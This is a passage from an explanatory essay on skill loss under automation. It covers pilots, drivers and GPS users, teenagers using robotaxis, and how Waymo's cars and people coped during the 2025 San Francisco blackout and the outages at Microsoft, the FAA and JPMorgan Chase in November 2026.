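In Gan and Gan's example, the job requires a skill of 1, training takes four periods and $q$ is 0.9, so the staff must start with a skill of $1/0.9^3$, or about 1.372.

| Period after the failure | Skill if staff start at 1 | Skill if staff start at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Staff who were just good enough on the day of the failure fall short from the next period on. To remain good enough until the new training takes effect, they need to start with 37 per cent more skill than the job requires. The loss rate is hypothetical, and a single rate could not describe Casner's pilots, whose steering skills seem to have declined less than their navigation skills. Each skill would need its own measured value of $q$.

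The model also quantifies Bainbridge's irony that better automation can leave operators less prepared. In one simulation, Gan and Gan replace a mediocre checker with an excellent one. While the checker works, detection of errors rises from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent, and extra human skill prevents so few errors that the organisation stops paying for practice. When the excellent checker fails, the staff catch only 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75.0 per cent under the mediocre checker. Most of that gap closes after ten periods of rebuilding. The simulated managers let the skill go even though they foresee its loss, bear the full cost of every error, and have a checker that is out of action about a fifth of the time, whichever one they use. If real managers reason in the same way, voluntary practice will shrink as automation improves, which is a reason to make it compulsory wherever a failure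 would be intolerable.

### Compulsory practice in aviation

Aviation has long required pilots to keep their skills in practice. Under US rules, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they are going to fly. Since March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also required airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand without reliable airspeed and to recover from a full stall, the two things that the crew of Air France flight 447 failed to do. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) notes that simulator instructors routinely introduce faults so that pilots practise diagnosing a problem as well as flying through it.

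These rules don't cover most of an ordinary flight. A pilot can make the three takeoffs and landings and leave the autopilot on in between. In 2013 the FAA, citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to build more hand-flying into normal operations and training, but it did not set a minimum. Three years later, Gan and Gan report, an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation stayed proficient at flying manually, and that it was not in a good position to determine how often they flew manually.

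That audit is now ten years old and may not describe current oversight. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots said they at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but most of them left on the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. None practised navigating without the computer, the task that gave them so much trouble. Their answers suggest that a count of manual flying would have to include flying without these aids, because pilots who only had to log hours of hand-flying would mostly practise the skills that last best anyway.

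US rules for nuclear reactor operators are stricter about routine work. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 supervised hours before returning. Every operator also takes an operating test each year. Gan and Gan suggest a similar scheme for people who check the work of AI, in which the number of errors they must be able to catch alone would set the minimum practice.

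Overall, flying became much safer while automation spread, as Casner acknowledged in his 2019 paper on drivers. This doesn't prove that pilots kept their skills, because they rarely need them. It also can't isolate the effect of compulsory practice, because engines, weather radar and collision warnings improved over the same decades. It does show that a profession can automate heavily and become safer while it keeps training and testing its members. Airlines have simulators, paid training time and a regulator that can ground a pilot who fails. Most drivers never take another driving test after their first, so aviation's safety record is a poor guide to how they will fare.

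## Driving and route-finding as everyday skills

Most drivers discover that they have lost a skill only when they need it. Researchers know little about how often this happens. Some have measured how people drive in the minutes after a period of automated driving, and others have asked drivers whether they feel out of practice. Nobody seems to have published a study that tests people driving by hand, follows them through several years of automated driving and then tests them again. Liu and Hiraoka state that driving skill will decline as people get fewer chances to drive, but they present no data of their own.

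### The first miles after automation

Louw, Goncalves and colleagues tested drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds for *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* (2020). The drivers first followed another car by hand. Automation then took over and stayed either 0.5 or 1.5 seconds behind the car in front, or 29 or 88 feet at the system's top speed of 40 miles an hour. Half the drivers could look at the road, and the others played a game on a touchscreen.

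The 28 people whose data the researchers analysed followed the vehicle ahead more closely when they drove by hand again than they had at the start. The change was larger after the automation had kept the shorter gap. It made no apparent difference whether they had been free to watch the road or playing the game, and they didn't seem to know that their driving had changed.

Everyone in this experiment used the automation, so the closer following might have come from spending longer in the simulator. An earlier German experiment, which Louw and colleagues cite, included a comparison group, and its results make that explanation less likely. Nineteen people drove by hand, travelled about 20 miles in an automated convoy just 0.3 seconds behind the car in front, and then drove by hand again. Their average gap fell from 2.7 seconds before the convoy to 2.1 seconds after it, a difference of about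 55 feet at 62 miles an hour. Among 22 people who drove by hand throughout, the gap did not shrink. Both groups wandered more within the lane as time went on, so the automation probably didn't cause that.

The convoy drivers returned to roughly their old following distance after about six miles. A skill lost through lack of practice is unlikely to return in six minutes, so they had probably become used to seeing a car close ahead, or had concluded that it was safe. Following too closely could still cause a crash, but a warning about distance in the first few minutes might be enough to correct it.

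Repeated use of driver assistance doesn't necessarily make drivers worse in an emergency. The road-safety site Safe Home Alabama summarises a simulator study in which people used Level 1 systems over several sessions. As they adapted to the systems, their responses to emergencies did not get worse, and they could give more attention to the road ahead. But a Level 1 system leaves either the steering or the speed to the driver, so these people were still practising part of the driving task.

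### Control, hazards and judgement

Driving requires physically controlling the car, noticing hazards and deciding how to respond to unusual ones. These skills may fade at different speeds, and there is a different kind of evidence about each.

Complaints about losing car-control skills are mostly about parking. For *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 Australians whose cars had at least three assistance or warning features. Some thought they had become worse at braking, steering or parking. One man said his wife could not reverse properly into a space in a borrowed car without a rear-view camera. Another driver could not imagine parking without one.

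Nobody tested how well these people parked before or after they got the cameras. A driver who struggles for a day in a borrowed car may have lost a skill, or may only need a few attempts to get used to looking over their shoulder again. A camera also gives drivers a better view while leaving the steering to them, and they may be right to prefer having one.

Automation's effect on hazard perception has been measured, but only while people were using it. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an experiment at Macquarie University in Australia in which people covered about six kilometres in a simulator. Those using automation reacted more slowly than those driving by hand, both to hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and to surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. Yet they rated their awareness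 of the situation higher. Someone who commutes with automation for years presumably gets less practice at spotting hazards, but this experiment did not test whether they are then slower when they drive themselves.

The result is also a reason for caution about surveys of drivers' confidence, which supply most of the evidence on judgement. A group centred on the University of Salzburg studied the subject in *You never forget how to drive* (Trösterer, Gärtner and colleagues, 2016). The group planned a questionnaire (SECAN-Lab, *Driver Questionniares*) to compare frequent drivers with people who had returned to driving after a long break, and to find out which skills disappear and how soon. According to scilog's *When the autopilot hands over to the human driver*, people who had not driven for a while felt fairly secure about traffic rules, but were less sure that they could react to danger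 and felt uncomfortable overtaking a lorry.

Drivers may have been too confident about the rules. The New Zealand AA's *Is it inevitable that our driving skills reduce over time?* describes a study of drivers' knowledge that did not involve automation. It identifies the real risk as old habits and changes in the rules, which drivers can miss even if they have forgotten nothing.

*Driver De-Skilling and its Effect for Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2018), from the same Salzburg research, reports an online study suggesting that how well people first learned to drive matters more than the skill they have since lost. That summer, the EU Urban Mobility Observatory's *Autonomous cars require good car drivers* (2018) said that drivers "forget how to drive to some extent", which is a stronger claim than a survey of confidence can support.

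The Salzburg team also had two groups practise taking over from automation in a simulation. One group then stopped while the other continued, and the team tested both after six weeks. This is a better test because it separates the effect of stopping from differences between people who choose to drive a lot and people who don't. The team was still preparing the results for publication when scilog described the experiment.

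Even choosing what to measure is difficult. For a Czech project on driving after long breaks, *Measuring Performance During a Fallback Procedure in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gregorovič and Horáková, 2022) tested a computer task in which 48 volunteers reacted to traffic scenes after doing something else. Switching attention back to the road made their performance slightly worse, but the researchers could not yet say whether the task worked well enough to use.

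Casner's 747 pilots still flew well by hand but lost track of where they were. If drivers are like them, judgement in unusual situations should fade first and steering last. The Salzburg survey fits this order, since people worried more about danger than about rules. But the prediction is inferred from aviation, and the Australian drivers' trouble with parking doesn't fit it well. One possible explanation is that a camera helps with every parking manoeuvre, while freeway assistance leaves drivers plenty of steering to do elsewhere. Skill loss may depend as much on how completely a system replaces a task as on whether the task is physical or mental.

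### What happened to route-finding

Drivers have already handed route-finding over almost completely to satellite navigation. Someone who uses it still steers and watches the traffic but no longer works out the route. This is the closest everyday precedent for automated driving, and researchers have been studying its effects for about twenty years.

In *Wayfinding with a GPS-based mobile navigation system*, Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) had 66 people find their way on foot along six routes. One group used a GPS device, another used a paper map and the third relied on direct experience of the route. The GPS users walked farther and stopped more often than the other two groups. They also walked more slowly, made larger errors when judging directions and drew less accurate sketch maps than the direct-experience group. A modern phone might well remove the extra stops, but it is less likely to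 improve the sketch maps, because people who follow instructions at each corner have little reason to notice how the streets connect.

These walkers failed to learn streets, which is different from forgetting them. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) looked for a decline in spatial memory in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*. They tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments and found that those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when finding their own way. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined most.

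It is hard to tell cause from effect here. People with a poor sense of direction have more reason to use navigation, so heavy users would do worse on these tests even if GPS did them no harm. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this explanation because the heavy users did not say they had turned to GPS because of a poor sense of direction. That gives their argument some support, but people aren't always good judges of their own abilities. The three-year follow-up is better evidence because it measures change in the same people, but it included only 13 of them. In a group that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to pass the usual test of significance, compared with 0.28 for 50 people. A study this small can therefore detect only a strong association, and it may well overestimate any association it finds.

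A later meta-analysis by Miola and colleagues (2024), *GPS use and navigation ability*, also linked heavier GPS use to poorer knowledge of the surroundings and a weaker sense of direction. Pooling studies makes chance a less likely explanation for the link, but it can't establish whether the GPS use or the poorer navigation came first if the studies tested each person only once. Researchers could find out by asking a random selection of regular users to go without GPS for a few months.

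Most people seem to have accepted losing whatever route-finding skill they lost by relying on their phones. The phone nearly always works, and someone who gets lost can stop and ask for directions. But a driver who has forgotten how to handle a skid has no time to ask for help, so people's willingness to give up map-reading is weak evidence that they could safely give up driving.

### Learning late or not at all

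Never-skilling is easier to study than deskilling because researchers can compare beginners who learned with different amounts of help. Such a study takes hours or weeks instead of years. One recent experiment did this with driving.

Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, taught 60 people either parallel parking or high-performance racing in a simulator. The standard way for software to help a learner is to blend its own actions with theirs:

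$$\pi_{\text{shared}} = \alpha\,\pi_{\text{expert}} + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{student}}$$

Here $\pi$ is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to the expert software. A high $\alpha$ prevents crashes, but it may lead learners to credit themselves with corrections the software made.

The researchers' alternative estimates how much a learner could gain from practising in each situation $s$:

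$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, \text{assisted}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, \text{unassisted}]$$

$R$ is a score for how well the task goes. $L$ is near zero if the learner can already manage the situation, because help adds nothing, or if the situation is hopeless even with help. In between, $L$ is high, and the software steers the learner towards those situations and then gives less help in them. On a racetrack, for example, a student who takes a bend cleanly on the ideal line may need practice at recovering after drifting wide.

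People who learned this way improved their unassisted driving by up to seven times as much as people who learned with standard blending. They also had half as many collisions as people who practised with no help. Seven times was the best result, and a ratio like this can look large simply because the other group hardly improved. A racing lesson in a simulator is also very different from a teenager's first year on the road. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that ordinary assistance can stop beginners from learning a driving task, and that designers can avoid much of the problem. One of the Australian drivers had the same worry and told Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios that new drivers should learn without the systems so that they know what to do without them.

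Teenagers can also avoid learning to drive altogether, and many in the United States were doing so long before robotaxis. *Recent Decreases in the Proportion of Persons with a Driver's License across All Age Groups* (Sivak and Schoettle, 2016) reports that the share of 16-year-olds with a licence fell from 46.2 per cent in 1983 to 31.1 per cent in 2008 and 24.5 per cent in 2014. Waymo did not open accounts for teenagers until 2025, so robotaxis did not cause this fall. More plausible causes are stricter licensing rules for teenagers, the cost of insurance and phones that let friends keep in touch without meeting.

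Robotaxi services are still too small to have much effect on the national figures. There are about four million Americans of each age, so a fall of 21.7 points means nearly 900,000 fewer licensed 16-year-olds. In January 2026 Waymo put the number of families with teen accounts in the hundreds. Any effect should appear first in the cities that have these accounts, and researchers could look for it by comparing the change in licensing there with the change in similar cities without them. If the share of 16-year-olds with a licence fell from 25 to 21 per cent in cities with teen accounts and from 25 to 23 per cent elsewhere, robotaxis might account for 2 of the 4 points.

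So far there are only stories about individual families. Straight Arrow News' *How Waymo is changing the playbook for teens learning to drive* describes Karly Treacy of Los Angeles, who was relieved when her eldest daughter said she did not want to drive. Her family and two others began sharing a Waymo on most days to and from a school about 90 minutes away. The robotaxi made the daughter's reluctance easier to live with but did not cause it. A Phoenix family in the same article used Waymo for a 14-year-old who was too young for a licence, so those rides replaced lifts from parents.

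Cost could push more families the same way. Straight Arrow News reports that full insurance averages $500 a month with a teenage driver on the policy. It compares this with the Phoenix family's $40 round trips and puts the break-even point at 12 or 13 outings a month. The comparison favours Waymo by counting the full $500, since the parents would pay part of that to insure themselves anyway. But it also leaves out fuel, repairs and the car itself, which would make driving more expensive. Robotaxis may be cheaper for a teenager who goes out twice a week, but probably not for one who drives to school every day.

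Families who put off lessons may only be postponing the risk. American states license new teenage drivers in stages, and the early stages often restrict driving at night or with other teenagers in the car. Someone who starts at 25 may be more mature but is just as inexperienced, and usually drives without those restrictions. States could apply the same restrictions to beginners of any age.

Straight Arrow News also cites a 2022 study in which people who got a licence in their teens were more likely to report good health, more education and a job as young adults. The difference may be due as much to their families as to driving, since parents who can afford a car and insurance can usually give a child other advantages too.

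### When the skill still matters

If a car never needs a human driver, its passengers may not need to know how to drive, just as airline passengers don't need to know how to fly. Not learning to drive at 16 could even save lives, since drivers aged 16 to 19 have three times the fatal crash rate of drivers over 20, according to Straight Arrow News. An adult who gives up driving for a safer robotaxi may also be better off, even if they lose the skill.

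This argument holds for driverless cars if people ride in nothing else. It fails for driver assistance and for Level 3 cars, where a human is still the fallback. Alexander Meschtscherjakov, one of the Salzburg researchers, told scilog that drivers of Level 3 cars would need to be more skilled than today's drivers, because the car will hand over control in difficult moments.

Many people will also mix the two kinds of travel, taking robotaxis to work and driving a rented car on holiday. Their total risk depends on both how much they drive and how well:

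$$\text{crashes per year} = \text{miles driven} \times \text{crashes per mile}$$

If someone cuts their own driving from 10,000 miles a year to 1,000 and becomes twice as likely to crash on each mile, they will still have 80 per cent fewer crashes at the wheel. Lack of practice would have to make them ten times as dangerous per mile to cancel the benefit. But other road users who encounter them on the remaining 1,000 miles will face a more dangerous driver. Those miles may also be harder than the ones they gave up, because robotaxis will take over familiar city trips and leave people to drive mountain roads in the rain.

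In ordinary life, being unable to drive matters most in rural areas. Robotaxi companies have started in large cities, and someone who grows up in one without learning to drive may later want a job somewhere without robotaxis. Michael Okubajo, a transport consultant, warned in Straight Arrow News against relying on "a single mode with limited reach". A non-driver who moves can learn to drive, but lessons take time and money just when they are starting a new job.

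Shawn DuBravac, a technology analyst, told Straight Arrow News that nobody yet knows whether driverless cars could move large numbers of people during an evacuation or on flooded and damaged roads. There is no time to learn to drive during an emergency, so a household can prepare by making sure that at least one adult still drives regularly and has a car to use. This matters more than whether everyone in the house can drive.

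Nobody has found a good way to keep ordinary drivers in practice. The Salzburg team, which had interviewed pilots about staying proficient, suggested awarding drivers points for driving by hand at night or in heavy rain. Meschtscherjakov doubted that drivers would accept such demands as readily as pilots, who practise as part of their job. George Nasser, who led the Macquarie experiment, thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to train when they buy a car with new features, and would rather improve the displays that show what the car is doing. Better displays may help drivers take over in time, but they don't give them practice at driving by hand.

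Licence figures don't measure how many people have fallen out of practice, because someone who passed the test at 17 and has taken robotaxis for the past ten years still counts as a driver.

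## The San Francisco blackout and the outages of November 2026

When a system stops, the people who rely on it find out which skills and alternatives they still have. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars began stopping in the streets. In November 2026, failures at Microsoft, the FAA and JPMorgan Chase held up email, flights and payments in one week.

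### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

The fire left 130,000 homes and businesses without power, Fortune (2025) reported, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Human drivers should treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo designs its cars to do the same, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo gives its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At a dark traffic signal, a car would sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and says they had worked well in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some cars held up traffic while they waited for an answer.

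A backlog grows quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If 70 agents each answer one request a minute and 80 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait more than four minutes. Cars stuck in a junction also hold up other cars, which may then send requests too.

Seventy is roughly the number of agents Waymo had on duty in February 2026, but the rate of requests is invented, and the real average may have been much lower. The 7,000 crossings come to about 15 a minute if spread over the eight hours or so after the lights failed. Even if every crossing had needed a one-minute check, 15 agents could have kept up. The requests must have been bunched together, taken much longer than a minute, or also concerned other problems, such as police officers directing traffic by hand. Agents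 were also serving Waymo's other cities.

The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so each stopped about twice on average. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stoppages as cars. Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic.

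Waymo told the hearing that its cars had coped early in the blackout but ran into trouble in the evening. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, said problems began almost immediately. Lightsource reports a complaint about a stalled Waymo moments after the blackout began at 2.30 p.m., followed by 20 more between 4.30 and just after 10. Both accounts could be right if a few cars stopped early and most stopped later.

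### Who moved the cars

At least three Waymos got in the way of emergency crews, according to SFCTA, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Carroll's department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor reached a Waymo executive almost at once, but a city can't rely on its mayor to make these calls.

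People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Carroll said first responders had moved many stalled vehicles, though SFCTA's account of the hearing confirms only two removals. Waymo accepted that the city had been relying too much on emergency crews for this work.

Waymo did not pause its service immediately, because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the power company's estimates for restoring electricity were too optimistic. It later told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. At 7 p.m. on Sunday, just over a day after the blackout began, it announced that service would resume. TechSpot's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* reports that most customers had their power back by midday on Sunday, hours before the robotaxis returned.

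Families who had planned on a Waymo needed another way home. The 14-year-old who spent an hour and a half on public transport had been at a shopping mall, and her mother was at an event without a car. Buses and trains were running, but the blackout had disrupted them too. Her mother called the experience a nightmare in a San Francisco Chronicle article reprinted by Mass Transit. The family still trusts robotaxis, and the girl took one home in the rain a few weeks later. Their trust in the cars' driving may be reasonable, since a blackout is little evidence about how often the cars crash, but it is much better evidence about whether a ride will be available in an emergency.

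Waymo has since given its cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It would not say when it would have enough capacity to answer faster.

### A thousand drivers and a thousand identical cars

If a city has 1,000 human drivers, and each has a 1 per cent chance of getting stuck on any given day, whatever happens to the others, an average of ten get stuck each day. If a second city has 1,000 driverless cars with a shared fault that stops them all at once on 1 per cent of days, the average is also ten a day.

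| | Independent drivers | Cars with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number stuck per day | 10 | 10 |
| Ordinary day | Usually 4 to 16 | 0 |
| Chance that more than 30 are stuck | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all 1,000 are stuck | Practically zero | 1 in 100 |

The first city can buy enough tow trucks for 30 cars and never need more. In the second city, the same trucks would sit idle for about three months at a time and then be needed for 1,000 stuck cars in one day. An ambulance can usually get around one stalled car, but it may have no way through if cars have stalled at every junction.

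Most real failures fall between these extremes. If $n$ cars each have a chance $p$ of getting stuck, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the number stuck is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

With 1,000 cars that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, $\sigma$ is about 3 if they fail independently and about 99 if they all fail together. A correlation of 0.01 raises $\sigma$ from 3 to 10, so a city can have much worse days than it expects even if failures are only weakly correlated.

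A blackout also affects human drivers all at once, because they all face the same dark signals. Waymo says the failed lights were the main cause of the gridlock, which is plausible. But each human driver can decide when to go without waiting for the same small group of staff to answer.

### Microsoft's day without email

Microsoft's outage began on 12 November 2026 and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Most of the people affected couldn't open their mailboxes. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, Microsoft said the trouble began with a software fix that it had started installing in July on its gateways, the servers that direct traffic to its services. The fix contained a defect that appeared only under certain loads. Microsoft's tests missed it because they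 used different traffic and less powerful machines.

The defect caused no trouble for more than three months. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, switched to the gateway that also handled email. Nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. When American traffic reached its daily peak, servers began to stop responding, and their work moved to the ones still running.

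More than 80 per cent of the servers failed in less than two hours, and a separate fault disabled the barriers that should have contained the damage. If the total load stays the same, losing 14 per cent of servers increases the workload of each remaining server by 16 per cent, while losing 80 per cent increases it to five times the normal level.

According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), engineers then had to take each server out of use, restart it, install a patch, restart it again and put it back into use. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) reports that no email was lost, because the system queued messages and delivered them later.

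During the outage, some staff in Britain's National Health Service fell back on paper records, and police told people with urgent concerns to phone them. Some hospitals still cancelled operations, and the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals. Staff could record a patient's details by hand, but they still needed a way to send them to a specialist in another hospital.

### The four-hour ground stop

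The next afternoon, radar and radio signals became unstable at 17 of the 22 US air traffic control centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*, the instability began at 3.36 p.m. Eastern Time, and the FAA ordered the stop at about 3.54 and lifted it at 8.15. The halt lasted about four hours and 20 minutes, though many reports round it up to nearly five.

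Officials traced the problem to a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing old equipment. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports testimony by Bryan Bedford, who heads the FAA, that a technician had tried to install the router on 21 October and failed. When he tried again on 13 November, he didn't know that the fibre-optic line had a fault. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through", and a flood of messages spread over a backup copper line.

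Officials and companies give different causes:

- L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, according to Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). Technicians had installed the same devices at least 68 times without trouble.
- Transportation secretary Sean Duffy blames L3Harris for configuring the router wrongly, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*.
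- Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary made the new router, says that it worked as the installer had configured it.
- Cisco, which made the older routers, says L3Harris put devices with a certain broadcasting feature at the edge of the network instead of the centre. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* carries a Wall Street Journal account of Cisco's report.

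Each company has a reason to blame another, and Bedford's findings are preliminary. But the accounts are largely compatible, because a faulty line, a badly chosen setting and two makes of router could all have contributed. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate.

L3Harris stabilized the network by blocking the Arkansas site and another in Texas, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026). In the meantime, controllers still had some working radio frequencies and radar feeds, and established procedures for using them. Pilots and controllers safely landed the about 3,500 aircraft that were in the air. Medical, police and military flights continued.

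Keeping aircraft on the ground reduced the work to what people could manage with the remaining equipment. This works well because an aircraft at its gate does little harm to anyone else. But a driverless car that stops in a junction can delay an ambulance for someone else, even if stopping protects its own passengers.

Many stranded passengers turned to the roads. Weissert, Funk and Golden (2026), in *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out*, describe people rushing to find buses and trains, and a college football team that took a bus to its game in Mississippi. Kansas City's mayor, stuck in Denver, wrote that he wasn't scared to drive the roughly 600 miles home that night and had done it before (KCUR, *Kansas City travelers face lingering delays after FAA ground stop*, 2026). He had that option because he could drive, a skill that a count of his flights would not reveal.

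### How many flights

Reports of 9,000 cancelled flights and of 18,000 can both be right, because they use different sources and cover different periods. Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained* gives the FAA's figures for the first day, and IBTimes UK gives those of the tracking site FlightAware. Two Straits Times articles, *US flight cancellations top 17,000 in worst tech-related outage* and *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*, cover a longer period.

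| Cancelled flights | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 9,082 | Major airlines on 13 November, counted by the FAA |
| 9,132 | Flights within, into or out of the US on 13 November, counted by FlightAware |
| 12,462 | The FAA's total for 13 November, including the 9,082 |
| More than 17,000 | 13 to 15 November, counted by the data firms Flighty and Cirium |
| More than 18,000 | Three days, in the figure reported with Duffy's testimony |

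The FAA's larger total probably includes private flights. In *More than 10K flight delayed, cancelled Saturday after FAA ground stop*, Yancey-Bragg, Garrison and colleagues quote Bedford as saying that about 12,000 flights "were lost", including private jets, general aviation and commercial trips. None of these figures isolates the effect of the ground stop, since airlines cancel some flights every day. The three-day totals also include flights that airlines cancelled after the order ended because their aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. Airlines expected nearly normal service by Monday 16 November.

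### Other failures and the talk of an attack

A fault at JPMorgan Chase that Monday delayed transactions for its customers and for people sending them money. The bank blamed a software bug that affected its internal hardware systems. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) adds that the fault delayed access to accounts and to the payment service Zelle at several banks. Customers could still pay with cash or from an account elsewhere, but those with neither had to wait until the bank fixed the fault.

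United Airlines delayed departures the same day because of a fault in its own systems. On Tuesday, Apple blamed an internal update for trouble with its App Store and music service, Marriott reported a technical problem with sign-ins, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network for classified messages during what it called routine maintenance.

Companies and officials said they had no evidence that these failures were linked or that attackers had caused them. Financial Express' *US FAA ground stop* reports that on the first day the homeland security secretary had not yet ruled out a cyberattack or a rogue AI system. By the next day, Duffy said that neither a cyberattack nor an AI scheduling tool was to blame, according to The Straits Times' *Thousands of US flights cancelled, delayed as air travel system recovers*. Microsoft also ruled out AI as the cause of its outage.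 In a separate incident that month, an unclassified CIA system was attacked, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL that cites a person familiar with the attack.

In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*, T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, calls pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspects that a shared supplier, update or dependency caused the outages. Herbert Lin of Stanford thinks a common cause is very unlikely but would not rule it out.

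The probability of six failures in a week depends on how often such failures normally happen. If there is one newsworthy outage a week on average, and outages are independent, the chance of six or more in some calendar week of a given year is about 3 per cent. If there are two a week, the chance is about 58 per cent. The list includes both air traffic control and Marriott's sign-in page, which suggests that many other systems could have failed and been added to it. Reporters were probably also looking harder for outages by Tuesday. Marlin's argument is therefore weak without a base rate. The detailed explanations for the Microsoft and FAA failures also don't require an attacker.

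AI may have played a less direct part. AI tools had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations were hurrying to fix them. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this patching had caused the NSA's outage. That is one official's account, and nobody has shown that patching caused the outages at the FAA or the bank.

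Marcus Rogers, a computer forensics specialist at Purdue University, argued that if a small human error can do this much damage, a deliberate attack might do more. His point holds whatever caused the outages, and it is a good argument that these systems are fragile. It is much weaker evidence that people are totally dependent on them, because service came back within hours or days and people used paper, telephones and roads in the meantime. But those substitutes might not be enough in a longer outage. A hospital that can manage on paper for a day may not be able to do so for a month.

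### What backups cost

A second supplier offers the most protection when its failures are independent of the first's. If two independent systems each fail on 1 per cent of days, both will be down on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Keeping them independent is difficult. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft already had two gateway systems of different designs, so that it could move services from one to the other in trouble, but moving Teams between them added load that helped set off the defect. Microsoft now plans to divide up its gateway capacity and make its failure zones smaller, which should contain the next fault better but may leave more equipment idle on ordinary days.

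The FAA relies on one contractor, which owns the network and billed the agency $950 million in fiscal 2026. Duffy wants AT&T, Verizon and Lumen to run a replacement, as part of a $50 billion request that also covers airport towers and other facilities. Yet he told senators that changing contractors could add risk, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. L3Harris said the trouble arose where equipment from two manufacturers connected, and a network with more suppliers has more of these connections to test. A city with two robotaxi companies would have a similar problem if both fleets stopped at dark signals.

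Manual procedures are easier to write than to keep ready. After a router failure disrupted flights in 2009, the FAA adopted safeguards for changes to its network. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports that Bedford now says he doesn't think the safeguards have been effective. Waymo had a hotline for San Francisco's first responders, but it didn't have enough people to answer it in a citywide emergency. A joint drill would have taken some staff time, but it might have revealed the shortage before the blackout.

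Extra staff are more expensive, because keeping 70 more remote agents on duty around the clock would take about 300 full-time employees, given that a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40. Most of them would have little to do until the next blackout. On-call staff would be cheaper, but they would need regular practice and might be caught in the same emergency. California's new rules make slow responses harder to excuse because they give companies 30 seconds to answer calls from first responders.

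The most direct remedy is a car that can clear a junction without help. Waymo's software update is a step towards this, but it weakens a safety check the company had added. If the software misjudges dark junctions, it could cause collisions across the fleet instead of delays. A more modest aim is for the car to leave the junction slowly and park at the nearest safe kerb, though it may not find a space in gridlock. A long power cut could also take down the mobile network, and the car would then have to do this without remote staff. Waymo could test this manoeuvre on a closed course by switching off both the traffic lights and the connection to its staff.

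## Whether a society could become totally dependent on its machines

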